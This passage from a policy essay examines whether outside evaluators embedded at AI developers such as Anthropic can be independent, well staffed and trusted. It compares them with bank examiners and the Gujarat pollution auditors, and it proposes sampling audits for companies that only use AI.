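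Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the essay got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", by which he meant large companies shaping rules to suit themselves rather than examiners becoming lenient.

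The charge has some merit, because hosting evaluators, like assessing internal models, would take up a larger share of a small company's staff. Exempting small developers, as California and New York do, only partly solves this, because a growing company would lose the exemption and have to take on this work just as it started to compete with Anthropic. But a developer of that size may also have models that can break into other companies' systems, so it is hard to see why it should be exempt from inspection.

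A large company can also gain by making the rules weak. In October, The Next Web reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also lists complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility and points to sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. Calvin and Amodei can both be right, but the change is still a reason not to rely on a promise of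 access that the company can withdraw.

### Secrets, fees and too few inspectors

Developers worry most about leaks. Evaluators who work in the building will overhear things, and employees may tell them more than they would put in writing. Courts can also compel disclosure. A judge ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries protect comparable secrets with company-owned devices, escorts, logged access and locked rooms. Working on site can be safer than remote testing, which may require the developer to send credentials over the internet. They add that an evaluator who has temporarily agreed not to join a competitor may be less of a risk than an employee who is free to leave for one. That seems right for deliberate leaks, but it wouldn't prevent court-ordered disclosure.

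The independence of the evaluators is a harder problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR's October review is some evidence of independence, since it severely criticised Anthropic's methods under terms that allowed a veto, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a harsh finding put its access at risk.

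Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture fits this standard poorly, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. But inspectors can still be independent when the company they inspect pays for them. Banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

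A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this difference. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors who were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive, so spot checks would work less well on AI evaluators. Random assignment would also need more evaluation organisations than now exist.

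The shortage of inspectors is serious. JPMorgan, a far larger company, had about 110 examiners in 2012, compared with Anthropic's six evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply over time, and accept that until then evaluators will have to take staff away from other testing and research. The shortage also makes independence harder, because many people who understand these systems well enough to inspect them have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. A strict rule against such ties would leave fewer inspectors, while a loose one would encourage the deference that Beim found at the New York Fed.

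Inspection may also reassure people more than it should. Gyges suspects that embedding METR could be a way to avoid real oversight. The October review could easily give false reassurance if people remember that METR agreed the risk was low and forget why. Detailed reports that state what the evaluators could not see partly address this problem. JPMorgan's examiners published no such reports, so outsiders knew that the bank had inspectors but not which offices they had not inspected.

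### Companies that only use AI

Most companies that use AI internally don't need permanent on-site evaluators. An AI developer's mistake can pass into its next model and then to every customer, while a retailer whose rented assistant misreads its stock records mostly harms itself. There are also too many companies like the retailer. Giving 10,000 of them a team of six each would take 60,000 evaluators, and there are barely enough now for a handful of AI developers.

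Inspecting the developers would not be enough either. METR could establish that a model is honest and well monitored at Anthropic and still learn nothing about a bank that connects the model to loan files with a badly written instruction, so somebody has to check the bank's own system. Examiners already have the power to do this at large banks, but in the United States they lack guidance for generative AI. A recruitment agency that uses AI to sort applicants usually has no resident examiner.

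For companies like this, the case for inspection depends on whether the system makes decisions about people or can act without approval. A periodic audit of its results would often be enough. Suppose a tool like the one at Wells Fargo turns down customers, and 2% of its refusals are mistakes. An auditor who recalculates 150 refusals chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). This takes a few days and requires access to the files but not to the software.

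Auditors can't check a language model's summary of a loan application by recalculating it, but they could submit pairs of invented applications that differ in only one detail, such as the borrower's neighbourhood, and see whether the summaries differ in tone. They would need temporary access to the bank's actual system, with its instructions and data connections, and enough pairs to tell a small bias from the model's ordinary variation.
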